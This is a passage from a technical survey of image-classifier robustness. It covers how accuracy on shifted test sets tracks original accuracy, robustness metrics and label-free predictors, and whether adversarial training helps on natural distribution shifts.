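where d measures the distance between the sources. One choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. Suppose d is 0.2. Then a classifier with 80% ID accuracy may score anything from 60% to 100% on the new data, and one with 85% anything from 65% to 100%. The bound does not say which will do better. If the two sources rarely produce similar pictures, d is close to 1 and the bound excludes nothing.

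A bound of this form can make OOD accuracy predictable only by keeping it close to ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, OOD accuracy is predictable even though it is more than ten points lower than ID accuracy. The bounds are correct, but they have to cover the worst classifier and the worst shift at a given distance, and the classifiers people train and the new data they collect are evidently more regular than these worst cases. Miller and colleagues give a simple Gaussian model in which a line appears, but only for shifts chosen independently of the classifier.

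### Robustness as distance from the line

The line is the baseline for effective robustness. Taori and colleagues proposed the measure and used it to evaluate 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β the curve that gives the expected acc₂ for each acc₁. They fitted β to 78 models that had no special robustness training, on axes stretched with the logit, a close relative of the probit. The effective robustness of a model f is then

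$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Taori and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why accuracy on shifted data isn't enough to measure robustness. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but they would call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, while the second lost 14.

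The example has no β of its own, but the ImageNetV2 line can be used instead. On that line, the expected accuracy on the shifted data is 68.7% for a model with 80% on the original test set and 81.7% for a model with 90%. The first model's effective robustness is therefore +6.3 points and the second's is −5.7. The second model still makes fewer mistakes on the shifted data, so it is the better choice if only that matters. Effective robustness instead measures whether anything besides ordinary accuracy is helping.

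Effective robustness can also be high for bad classifiers. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good classifier with random guessing produces one above the line. The CIFAR-10 classifier above scores 95% on the old pictures and 87.9% on the new ones. If it guessed at random among the ten classes half the time, its accuracies would fall to 52.5% and 48.9%. The line predicts 43.5% on the new pictures for a classifier that scores 52.5% on the old ones, so the mixed classifier would have an effective robustness of 5.4 points despite being much less accurate on both sets.

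For this reason Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

For the half-guessing classifier, τ is −39 points. A useful treatment should make both ρ and τ positive. Few of the tested models had positive values of both, and none had large values of both.

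### A predictable loss can still be a large one

An R² of 0.996 measures how closely the points fit their line, not how far that line lies below the diagonal. A shift that halved every model's accuracy could produce an equally good fit.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports that a ResNet-34, an ordinary network with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, kept on average only 42% of that accuracy across the natural shifts tested. Its effective robustness may still be normal, because the line used to measure it is fitted to networks like this one. The paper instead uses an absolute standard, which requires at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and at least 90% of that accuracy on the shifted sets. Only three models met it for natural shifts in 2022, all trained on captioned web pictures. The absolute standard seems more relevant to a hospital or a car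 maker, but it is too crude to show whether a training method does anything new.

The line is also hard to use in practice, because its slope and intercept differ from shift to shift and fitting them takes labelled pictures from the new source. Someone who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. Without them, if there is a line, accuracy on the original test set predicts how models will rank on the new pictures, but not how accurate each will be.

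### Using agreement instead of labels

Baek and colleagues found a way round this for neural networks. They measured how often two networks give the same label to the same picture, which can be done on new pictures without knowing the correct labels. When they plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for many pairs of networks, again on the probit scale, the points fell on a line whenever the accuracies did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, compared with 0.946 and −0.309 for accuracy.

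There is no obvious reason for this match. Two networks can agree on a wrong answer, and agreement is not defined in terms of accuracy. The match also fails for other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods. These often have an agreement line, but it differs from their accuracy line.

The simpler of their two estimators fits the agreement line and then applies it to a network's ID accuracy. For the network with 82.9% on ImageNet it gives 74.2% on ImageNetV2, two points above the true 72.2%. The other, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreements. For a pair h and h′ it assumes that

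$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h)+p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h')\big) = q_{\mathrm{OOD}} + a\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\mathrm{ID}}(h)+p_{\mathrm{ID}}(h')\big) - q_{\mathrm{ID}}\Big)$$

where p is a network's accuracy and q the pair's agreement, both on the probit scale. Everything on the right is measurable without new labels. Each pair supplies one equation, and with at least three networks the equations determine all the unknown OOD accuracies. Saved copies of a single network from different stages of its training will do, at some cost in precision.

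The mean error of ALine-D was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues sum up the error as at most 2% where the line holds, which is slightly generous. On CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of CIFAR-10, it was 3.9 points, and this was the one shift with a tight line on which the slopes for accuracy and agreement differed by more than chance. On the tumour slides and the wildlife cameras, where they found no tight line, the errors were about 5 points. (They fitted one line to all the wildlife models, apparently including both of the groups that Miller and colleagues kept apart, which may be why they count as a failure what the earlier paper counts as a looser success.)

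The more valuable claim may be that users know not to trust the estimate when agreement does not fall on a line. An error of five points is much less dangerous when users have that warning.

### How the predictors have fared since

*Agreement-on-the-Line* tested its own method mostly on networks trained from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to classifiers built on CLIP and found that the results depend on how the networks are made to differ from one another. It also lists data sets with low correlation.

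Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader independent test in *ODP-Bench*, evaluating ten predictors on 1,444 models and 29 shifts, two of them in text rather than images. They scored each predictor by rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts the models in the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if its order is exactly reversed. Agreement does well on the shifts where the line was already known, scoring 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.973 on ObjectNet and 0.859 on satellite images. It passes 0.7, their threshold for an effective predictor, on 20 of the 29 shifts, more than any of the other nine predictors.

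The other nine include some of the shifts people most want to predict. The correlation is 0.508 for wildlife cameras, 0.197 for ImageNet-A and −0.637 for the tumour slides, where a hospital choosing a model by agreement would tend to get one of the worse ones. No predictor worked everywhere, and most did best on synthetic corruptions, which earlier papers had used most. A high rank correlation is also a weaker result than a small error. On ImageNetV2, ID accuracy alone ranks the models almost correctly, so the high correlation there adds little.

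*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison that reports errors in percentage points. Its method uses a second model, CLIP, to estimate a classifier's error rate. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the classifier's confidence, blends the two sets of predictions, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the blend. A threshold set on labelled in-distribution images converts this agreement into an estimated error rate. Averaged over 18 test sets, the estimate was off by 6.53 points, the lowest error of all the methods compared, and the next best was off by 6.72. The error was 2.16 points on natural ImageNet shifts but 12.42 on shifted handwritten digits.

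CLIP's contribution appears modest. When Li and colleagues replaced its predictions with random numbers, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still better than several established methods. Much of the method's accuracy must therefore come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold. A simple disagreement method did badly in the same comparison, with an average error of 14.87 points. That method takes the rate of agreement as its estimate of accuracy, without fitting a line. ALine-D does fit a line, and Li and colleagues did not test it, so the result does not show how well it would perform.

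Mahbub and Biswas go further and use no images from the new source. Their score, STAMP, measures whether a model's output changes less between two images of the same class than between images of different classes. Across 27 ImageNet models, its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.984, and it remained informative after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy. If that holds up, the original test images contain information about OOD performance that accuracy on those images doesn't capture.

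Mahbub and Biswas's results on chest X-rays are less clear-cut. Across 44 models, STAMP's rank correlation averaged 0.715 over four outside collections, against 0.320 for an agreement-based estimator. But on three of the four, the models' ordinary scores at the original hospital predicted performance about as well as STAMP did, with probit-scale correlations of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.83 against STAMP's 0.75, 0.71 and 0.76. The fourth collection tests only for pneumonia. There the ordinary scores' correlation was only 0.45, and STAMP's rank correlation was 0.311. Recomputing STAMP for pneumonia raised its rank correlation to 0.663, but this requires knowing in advance which disease the new data will cover.

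## Does resistance to adversarial examples carry over to natural shifts?

Ordinary test accuracy predicts which of two classifiers will do better on many kinds of new photographs. Also knowing their adversarial accuracy usually doesn't improve the prediction, because on most of the natural shifts that researchers have tried, classifiers that resist attacks do no better than their ordinary accuracy predicts. They do lose less accuracy than expected between neighbouring frames of a video and, in some cases, on drawings. But several experiments suggest that they rely more on an object's background than undefended classifiers do.

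### A test with 204 models

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, largely to answer this question. Eighty-six of the models had some robustness treatment, such as adversarial training, training on distorted images or a modified architecture, and 30 were trained on far more data than standard ImageNet contains. The conditions covered natural shifts, 38 kinds of image corruption at five severities, and four PGD attacks of 100 steps each.

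The attacks were limited to small perturbations (0.5/255 and 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.1 and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm), so some undefended networks still scored above zero. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 21% accuracy over the four attacks, and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 averaged about 60%.

The researchers computed each model's effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) under adversarial attack and on ImageNetV2. They correlated the two measures, leaving out the standard models because those define the trend. The Pearson coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relation, was −0.05. It was 0.24 when they used image corruptions instead of attacks.

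Adversarial training nearly tripled the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from −0.77 to +0.53 points. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.13% to 62.42%. On the ImageNetV2 trend line, those figures correspond to about 63% accuracy on the new photographs for the ordinary network and about 50% for the defended one, so the defended network would make roughly 13 more errors per hundred photographs.

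An appendix repeats the calculation for the other natural shifts and reports slightly different results for ImageNetV2. Each number in the table is a correlation between effective robustness on altered images and on the natural shift.

| Natural shift | Correlation with attacks | Correlation with corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | 0.02 |
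| ImageNet-R | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Single video frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Single video frames, YouTube | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Worst of several neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Worst of several neighbouring frames, YouTube | 0.70 | 0.52 |

For ImageNetV2, none of the four attacks is a useful predictor even when taken separately, with correlation coefficients from −0.05 to 0.01. Resistance to attacks correlates strongly only with robustness to changes between neighbouring video frames.

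### Neighbouring video frames

The two video tests start from anchor frames, in which reviewers have confirmed the object's class. Each anchor has up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person. A classifier gets credit only if it labels every one of them correctly.

The video frames are natural images, but the score, like adversarial accuracy, is the worst result over a set of near-copies of one picture. In an attack, the set contains every image within ε of the original, and here it contains the frames recorded within a fraction of a second or so. It is therefore not very surprising that this is where resistance to attacks carries over. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the ImageNet-Vid frames and 4.9 on the YouTube frames.

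The defended networks' actual accuracy was less impressive. Among ResNet-50 variants, which can be compared fairly with the untreated network, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid and −0.7 on YouTube. The defended networks lost less accuracy between the anchor and the worst neighbour, but they started so much lower that they usually ended lower too. On the YouTube frames the difference was small, and some defended networks were more accurate than the untreated one. The only network that combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on both sets (2.4 and 7.4 points) had trained on 300 million extra pictures rather than on adversarial examples.

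Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues were more hopeful in their 2020 survey. They argued that adversarial robustness can act as a proxy for robustness to distribution shift, by giving a lower bound on it, and that well-tuned adversarial training improves robustness to a wide range of shifts. They also conceded that the bound is unavailable when the norm that limits the attacker does not match the changes that occur naturally. The video results are consistent with both the argument and this limitation. A norm on pixel values loosely captures the small movements between consecutive frames, but it captures almost none of the difference between two photographers' choices of subject.

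### Drawings and other renditions

The gain is clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. One adversarially trained network with "feature denoising", extra layers that smooth its internal signals, had effective robustness of 22.7 points and relative robustness of 5.7 points. This means it was more accurate on the renditions than its undefended counterpart, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues found that related models also gained on both measures for ImageNet-Sketch.

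A possible reason is that adversarial training discourages classifiers from relying on fine texture, which a small perturbation can alter, and so makes them rely more on shape. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives an object's shape as an example of the robust features that adversarial training can extract. Shape can also survive natural shifts that remove texture, such as the change from a photograph of a dog to a pencil drawing that shows its outline without its fur.

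Still, the successful network combined two treatments, so its score does not show how much of the gain came from adversarial training and how much from the denoising layers. Other methods also do well on renditions. DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort training pictures without targeting the network's weaknesses, together reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points. A network trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy, had the best absolute accuracy among models without extra data, 57.8%. That network also started from a stronger architecture, and its effective robustness was 7.5 points. Across all the treated models, the correlation between resistance to attacks and accuracy on ImageNet-R is only 0.30, so adversarial accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a network will recognise drawings.

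### Unfamiliar backgrounds

Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a classifier can use the grass to recognise the cow. Researchers call the grass a spurious feature, because it appears with the label in the training data but isn't part of the cow, and they call the animal itself a core feature. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often makes a network rely more on spurious features.

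They compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with each architecture trained at five budgets for ℓ2 attacks and five for ℓ∞ attacks. One experiment used ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. In one version, each object's background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a picture of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a network depends on the background.

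When the backgrounds were randomised, nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the ResNet-50 with ℓ2 training at the largest budget lost 18.9%.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of land birds and water birds. In training, 95% of the birds appear in front of matching scenery. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on this set, and compared accuracy on birds in matching and mismatched scenery. The accuracy gap was wider than the ordinary baseline's for all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. In both experiments, the gap generally grew with the perturbation budget.

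A third kind of test adds noise to either the object or the background and measures which lowers accuracy more. With ℓ2 adversarial training, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background as the perturbation budget rose. With ℓ∞ training, the same happened on a dataset with ten classes but not on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Moayeri and colleagues also looked at ObjectNet, which deliberately varies the backgrounds of its images. They divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy and found that this ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. The same ratio for ImageNet-C corruptions stayed roughly constant. They concluded that adversarial training does harm specifically when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

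This comparison is weaker evidence than the background experiments because less accurate networks also tend to have lower ratios. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet kept 78% of its ImageNet accuracy and the best network in Recht and colleagues' study kept 87%, both without adversarial training. Effective robustness, unlike a simple ratio, accounts for this by using a fitted trend. With that correction, Taori and colleagues' correlation between resistance to attacks and ObjectNet performance is −0.19, which is in the same direction but small. ObjectNet changes both viewpoint and background, so its results cannot isolate the effect of either.

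### Why resisting attacks can mean using the background

Moayeri and colleagues explain their results with a linear model that predicts a number y from a list of features x by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up. Write θ for the weights and σ_θ² for the model's ordinary expected squared error. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution and an attacker may change them by up to ε in the ℓp norm, the expected squared error under attack is

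$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

where c₁ is √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁², about 0.36. The attacker's contribution is the term ε‖θ‖_q, the furthest that a permitted change can push the prediction. Adversarial training therefore accepts some extra ordinary error in exchange for weights with a smaller q-norm.

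Relying on a spurious feature can make a model harder to attack. If a core feature and a spurious feature rise and fall together in the training data, a model that puts a weight of 0.5 on each makes nearly the same predictions as one that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone. An ℓ2 attacker with a perturbation of size ε can shift the core-only model's prediction by ε, but can shift the other model's by only 0.71ε because the perturbation has to be split between two features. An ℓ1 attacker can shift the two-feature model's prediction by only 0.5ε. Using the spurious feature does no harm until the two features stop rising and falling together in new data.

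An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, so it can still shift the prediction by the full ε when a model divides its weight between features. Spreading the weight therefore doesn't help, unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third has the same effect on the prediction, and the attacker can shift the prediction by only ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that this is why ℓ∞ training increased background reliance on the ten-class set but not on the 1,000-class one. Ten classes tend to have very different backgrounds, so it takes a large change to make one background look like another, whereas among 1,000 classes there is nearly always another with similar scenery.

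In the model, core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for a cow and a field but not for a cow and its colour. The model also describes the goal of adversarial training rather than what a network learns from a finite set of pictures. Finally, it doesn't explain why some of the wider ResNet-50s that Moayeri and colleagues tested depended less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training than after ordinary training.

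*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, January 2026) covers such cases. The authors accept the earlier trade-off and study when it holds. Their model has two classes, a core feature that always matches the class, and a spurious feature that matches it with probability ζ. Each feature forms two clusters, one per value, and its separability m measures how far apart the clusters are compared with their spread. Full adversarial training perturbs the data afresh at every step. To keep the mathematics manageable, the authors instead train a classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result.

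They find that ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature when the bias is moderate (ζ well below 1). When the bias is severe, the perturbations help only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. To see why separability matters, suppose the core clusters sit at ±2 and the spurious ones at ±1, all with a standard deviation of 1, so that m (here the squared distance from zero) is 4 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious one. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 moves every cluster 0.5 towards zero, so m falls to 2.25 for the core feature and 0.25 for the spurious one. The core feature goes from four times as separable as the spurious one to nine times. If the two features were swapped, the same perturbation would increase the spurious feature's advantage.

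Wang, Pan and Wang checked these results on synthetic Gaussian data, including a run with full adversarial training, which behaved like the simplified version. Their work makes it less puzzling that half of the ℓ∞-trained networks had larger background gaps on ImageNet-9. We don't know whether separability explains that split, because there is no agreed way to measure how separable a cow is from a field in a photograph.

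The difference between the results on drawings and on backgrounds fits a distinction that *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training* takes from earlier work. In a diversity shift, the new data contain styles that the training data lacked, as when a classifier trained on cartoons meets sketches. In a correlation shift, familiar features occur in new combinations, such as a land bird over water. Methods that do well on one kind of shift tend to do badly on the other. Adversarial training seems to follow this pattern to some extent, since it helps some networks on renditions but hurts most ℓ2-trained ones on swapped backgrounds. ImageNetV2 does not strongly involve either kind of shift, and adversarial training makes almost no difference on it.

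Another experiment by Moayeri and colleagues complicates the idea that spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were mostly reddish and the other five mostly greenish, then trained ordinary networks on them. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more reliably, provided the test pictures kept the same tints. The tint was 0.25 of the full colour range, or about 64 levels, far larger than the customary attack budget of 8/255. A network can therefore rely on a cue that is useless in the real world and still be hard to attack, as long as the cue is too large for the attacker to erase.

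### Fine-tuning on a new task

Adversarial training has helped more when the network gets labelled examples of its new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) took networks trained on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and adapted them to 12 other classification tasks, including identifying aircraft models, pet breeds and kinds of food.

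Salman and colleagues adapted each network in two ways. The first, which takes less computation, was to keep the network fixed and train only a new final layer on its features. The defended networks had the higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, though on three of them the difference was about 0.2 points or less. Accuracy rose from 38.52% to 44.24% on aircraft, from 81.29% to 95.50% on CIFAR-10, and from 60.08% to 81.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The average gain over the 12 tasks was 5.2 points, but more than half of it came from the two CIFAR sets. When they instead retrained the whole network, the average gain shrank to about 0.8 points, and on two tasks the ordinary network had slightly higher accuracy.

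The CIFAR gains may arise because CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels across and, when enlarged to ImageNet size, have no fine detail for an ordinary network to exploit. When Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures from the other tasks to the same size and enlarged them again, the relation between accuracy and the perturbation budget used in training became much more similar across tasks. Without this resizing, the best budget was 3.0 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for CIFAR-100 and about a tenth as large for most other tasks. They picked the best budget for each task, so an untuned defended network would not necessarily do as well.

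These results show that adversarially trained networks can learn useful features despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Among six architectures adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the same architectures trained normally. Salman and colleagues therefore suggest that accuracy and resistance to attacks each help transfer separately, but that this is hard to see because raising one usually lowers the other.

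But fine-tuning removes most of what makes a distribution shift difficult. A network fine-tuned on labelled aircraft images can learn which of its features matter for aircraft, while one applied to a new hospital's scans without fine-tuning has to use the weights it already has. So a gain after fine-tuning is compatible with no gain on ImageNetV2.

### Does adversarial accuracy itself survive a shift?

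The tests so far have used natural pictures, with attacks serving only to sort the models. Defending a classifier against real attackers is a different problem, because they will attack whatever pictures it receives in use, whereas leaderboards measure adversarial accuracy by attacking the original test set.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured adversarial accuracy on shifted pictures for 706 models, far more than in nearly all previous work. They ran 60,700 evaluations, covering 23 natural and synthetic dataset shifts and six attacks of a kind not used in the models' training. Adversarial accuracy fell on average by 18% for CIFAR-10 models defended against ℓ∞ attacks, 31% for those defended against ℓ2 attacks, and 24% for ImageNet models defended against ℓ∞ attacks. The size of the fall varied considerably between models.

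Under many of the shifts, models' adversarial accuracy on the new pictures again rose in a straight line with their adversarial accuracy on the original ones. RobustBench had reported the same for three CIFAR-10 shifts, using 39 models from two closely related families of architecture. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that such similar models were almost bound to show this pattern, and that finding it across 706 varied models is more informative. Resistance to attacks on the original pictures therefore carries over reasonably well to attacks on new ones. Accuracy on new pictures that nobody has attacked is a separate matter, and neither is evidence for the other.

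Resistance to one kind of perturbation can also extend to others, depending on how the network was built. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks against ℓ∞ attacks on six small datasets, using two loss functions and three fine-tuning procedures. It then tested the resulting 1,440 configurations on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and on common corruptions. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, although attention-based networks, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, have become more popular. The TRADES loss beat standard adversarial training overall. Networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet were the best starting point when computation was scarce, but this advantage faded in larger networks. The largest network tested had about 90 million parameters, so the ranking may not apply to today's biggest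 classifiers.

All of those tests used altered images. The guide defends this by citing a 2021 study in which Laugros and colleagues reported that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness much better when the synthetic tests cover a broad range of perturbations. Taori and colleagues had already averaged over 38 kinds of corruption and obtained 0.24, so breadth can't fully explain the improvement, though the choice of corruptions may matter.

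### What a correlation near zero cannot prove

The −0.05 figure comes from models that existed in 2020. Their treatments were not assigned at random, and the models differ in architecture, training data and recipe all at once. The figure therefore describes only that collection of models and leaves several possibilities open.

A small benefit could go undetected, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varies. Even the main outliers among the more accurate models lie only one or two points above the trend. With 10,000 test pictures, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to one point either way. Some of that error is common to all models and cancels out, but the rest pulls a correlation towards zero. The data do exclude a large benefit. If tripling a network's accuracy under attack added ten points of effective robustness on new photographs, the plots would show it clearly.

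Pooling different kinds of model can also hide a relation within one kind. On ImageNet-R, the correlation with corruption robustness is 0.35 across all treated models, but 0.76 among those treated without adversarial training or extra data. Pooling could also be hiding a relation between resistance to attacks and performance on ImageNetV2.

Even a high correlation does not show how changing a model would affect its robustness. Effective robustness to brightened images has a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images scored −0.28 there, close to the −0.36 of a ResNet-50 without that training. Another network, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. Between video frames, however, it lost 18 points, almost as many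 as the ordinary network's 19.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny patterns, lowers its ordinary accuracy and, at least with ℓ2 budgets, tends to make it rely more on backgrounds. Effective robustness corrects for the lower accuracy but not for the reliance on backgrounds. If relying less on tiny patterns helps on new photographs and relying more on backgrounds hurts, the two effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero. The 204-model test is therefore strong evidence against using adversarial accuracy to predict performance on new photographs, but much weaker evidence that failures on adversarial examples and on new photographs don't share a cause.

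## Why can a classifier withstand random changes and fail on chosen ones?

An ImageNet photograph is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value. In a space that large, a step in a random direction makes almost no progress towards any particular place, including the boundary where a classifier changes its label. An attacker can compute the direction of the boundary and move straight towards it. Miller and colleagues used this difference between random and chosen changes to explain how a classifier that any attacker could break can still have predictable accuracy on new data. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to argue that adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes on noisy images are one phenomenon. The two arguments use nearly the same mathematics, although they seem opposed.

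### Two classes and a random shift

Researchers first observed the linear relationship between accuracy on old and new test sets in experiments. Miller and colleagues then looked for a simple model in which they could prove it.

Their model has two equally common classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs with label 1 scatter around a point μ, the class mean, and inputs with label −1 scatter around the opposite point, −μ. The scatter is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier consists of d weights, written θ. It multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Its accuracy on the original source D is

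$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of t, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio, the distance from the class mean to the classifier's boundary divided by the noise. The probit scale inverts Φ, so a classifier's accuracy on that scale equals this ratio.

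The new source D′ has a different mean and a different amount of noise:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

The number α stretches or shrinks the signal and γ does the same to the noise. Δ is a direction of length 1, picked at random from all directions without regard to θ, and β is how far the mean moves that way. Putting these into the accuracy formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

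Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. The last term depends on how much the random direction overlaps with the classifier's own direction, and in d dimensions that overlap is typically about 1/√d. Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta))\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

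Quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the permitted distance from the line.

### A worked case

In an example with 10,000 dimensions, noise of 1 and a class mean of length 2, the ideal linear classifier has weights that point along the class mean. This gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and an accuracy of 97.7%. The table shows how three shifts affect the classifier.

| Shift | Ratio afterwards | Accuracy |
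|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 97.7% |
| Mean moves by length 3 in a random direction | usually 1.97 to 2.03 | 97.6% to 97.9% |
| Mean moves by length 3 straight against the classifier | −1 | 15.9% |
| Signal shrinks to 0.7 of its strength | 1.4 | 91.9% |

The random move is longer than the signal itself, yet it changes accuracy by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. Its typical overlap with the classifier's direction is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so a move of length 3 shifts the ratio by only 0.03, and is as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it. The theorem's bound is looser. With δ = 0.05, it allows the ratio to change by 0.08, which would still leave accuracy at 97.2% or more. A move of the same length aimed against the classifier's direction lowers the ratio from 2 to −1, and accuracy drops far below the 50% of a coin toss. A random move would need a length of about 300 to have an effect of that size.

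Shrinking the signal resembles a natural loss of accuracy. It lowers the ideal classifier's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. A worse classifier with a ratio of 1 drops from 84.1% to 75.8%, because its ratio falls to 0.7. The better classifier stays ahead, and anyone who knows the slope can calculate both losses beforehand. Knowing that an attacker could reduce the ideal classifier's accuracy to 15.9% would not improve the calculation.

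Miller and colleagues also simulated the model with 100,000 dimensions and a random shift of length 0.5. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the line too, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers. They then replaced the random shift with one aimed at a single classifier. The aimed shift was only 0.015 long, a thirty-third of the length of the random one, but it lowered the target's ratio by about 0.47, whereas a random shift typically changed it by 0.05. The classifiers no longer followed the line, and the target's departure from it was the most visible.

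### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee holds only if the shift is independent of the classifier. A shift caused by a new camera is not chosen using the network's weights, but that alone doesn't make it independent. If a network relies on the grass behind cows and images from a new source lack grass, the shift is in a direction that harms the classifier, even though nobody chose it for that reason. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens and whether it involves the same non-robust features that attackers exploit.

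The theorem also assumes equally strong noise in every direction, and the linear relationship can fail when the noise is uneven. In one of the simulations, 490 directions have a variance of 1/2 and ten have a variance of 1/200. A classifier can gain accuracy by relying on the ten low-variance directions. Adding noise with a variance of 1/8 in every direction then raises the standard deviation about fivefold in those ten and by only 12% in the others, so classifiers that relied on the low-variance directions lose the most accuracy.

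Miller and colleagues tested this idea on the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures that had fitted a line poorly. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variances and correlations as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. So the model gave a correct reason why a shift might not follow the line, which after-the-fact explanations usually fail to do.

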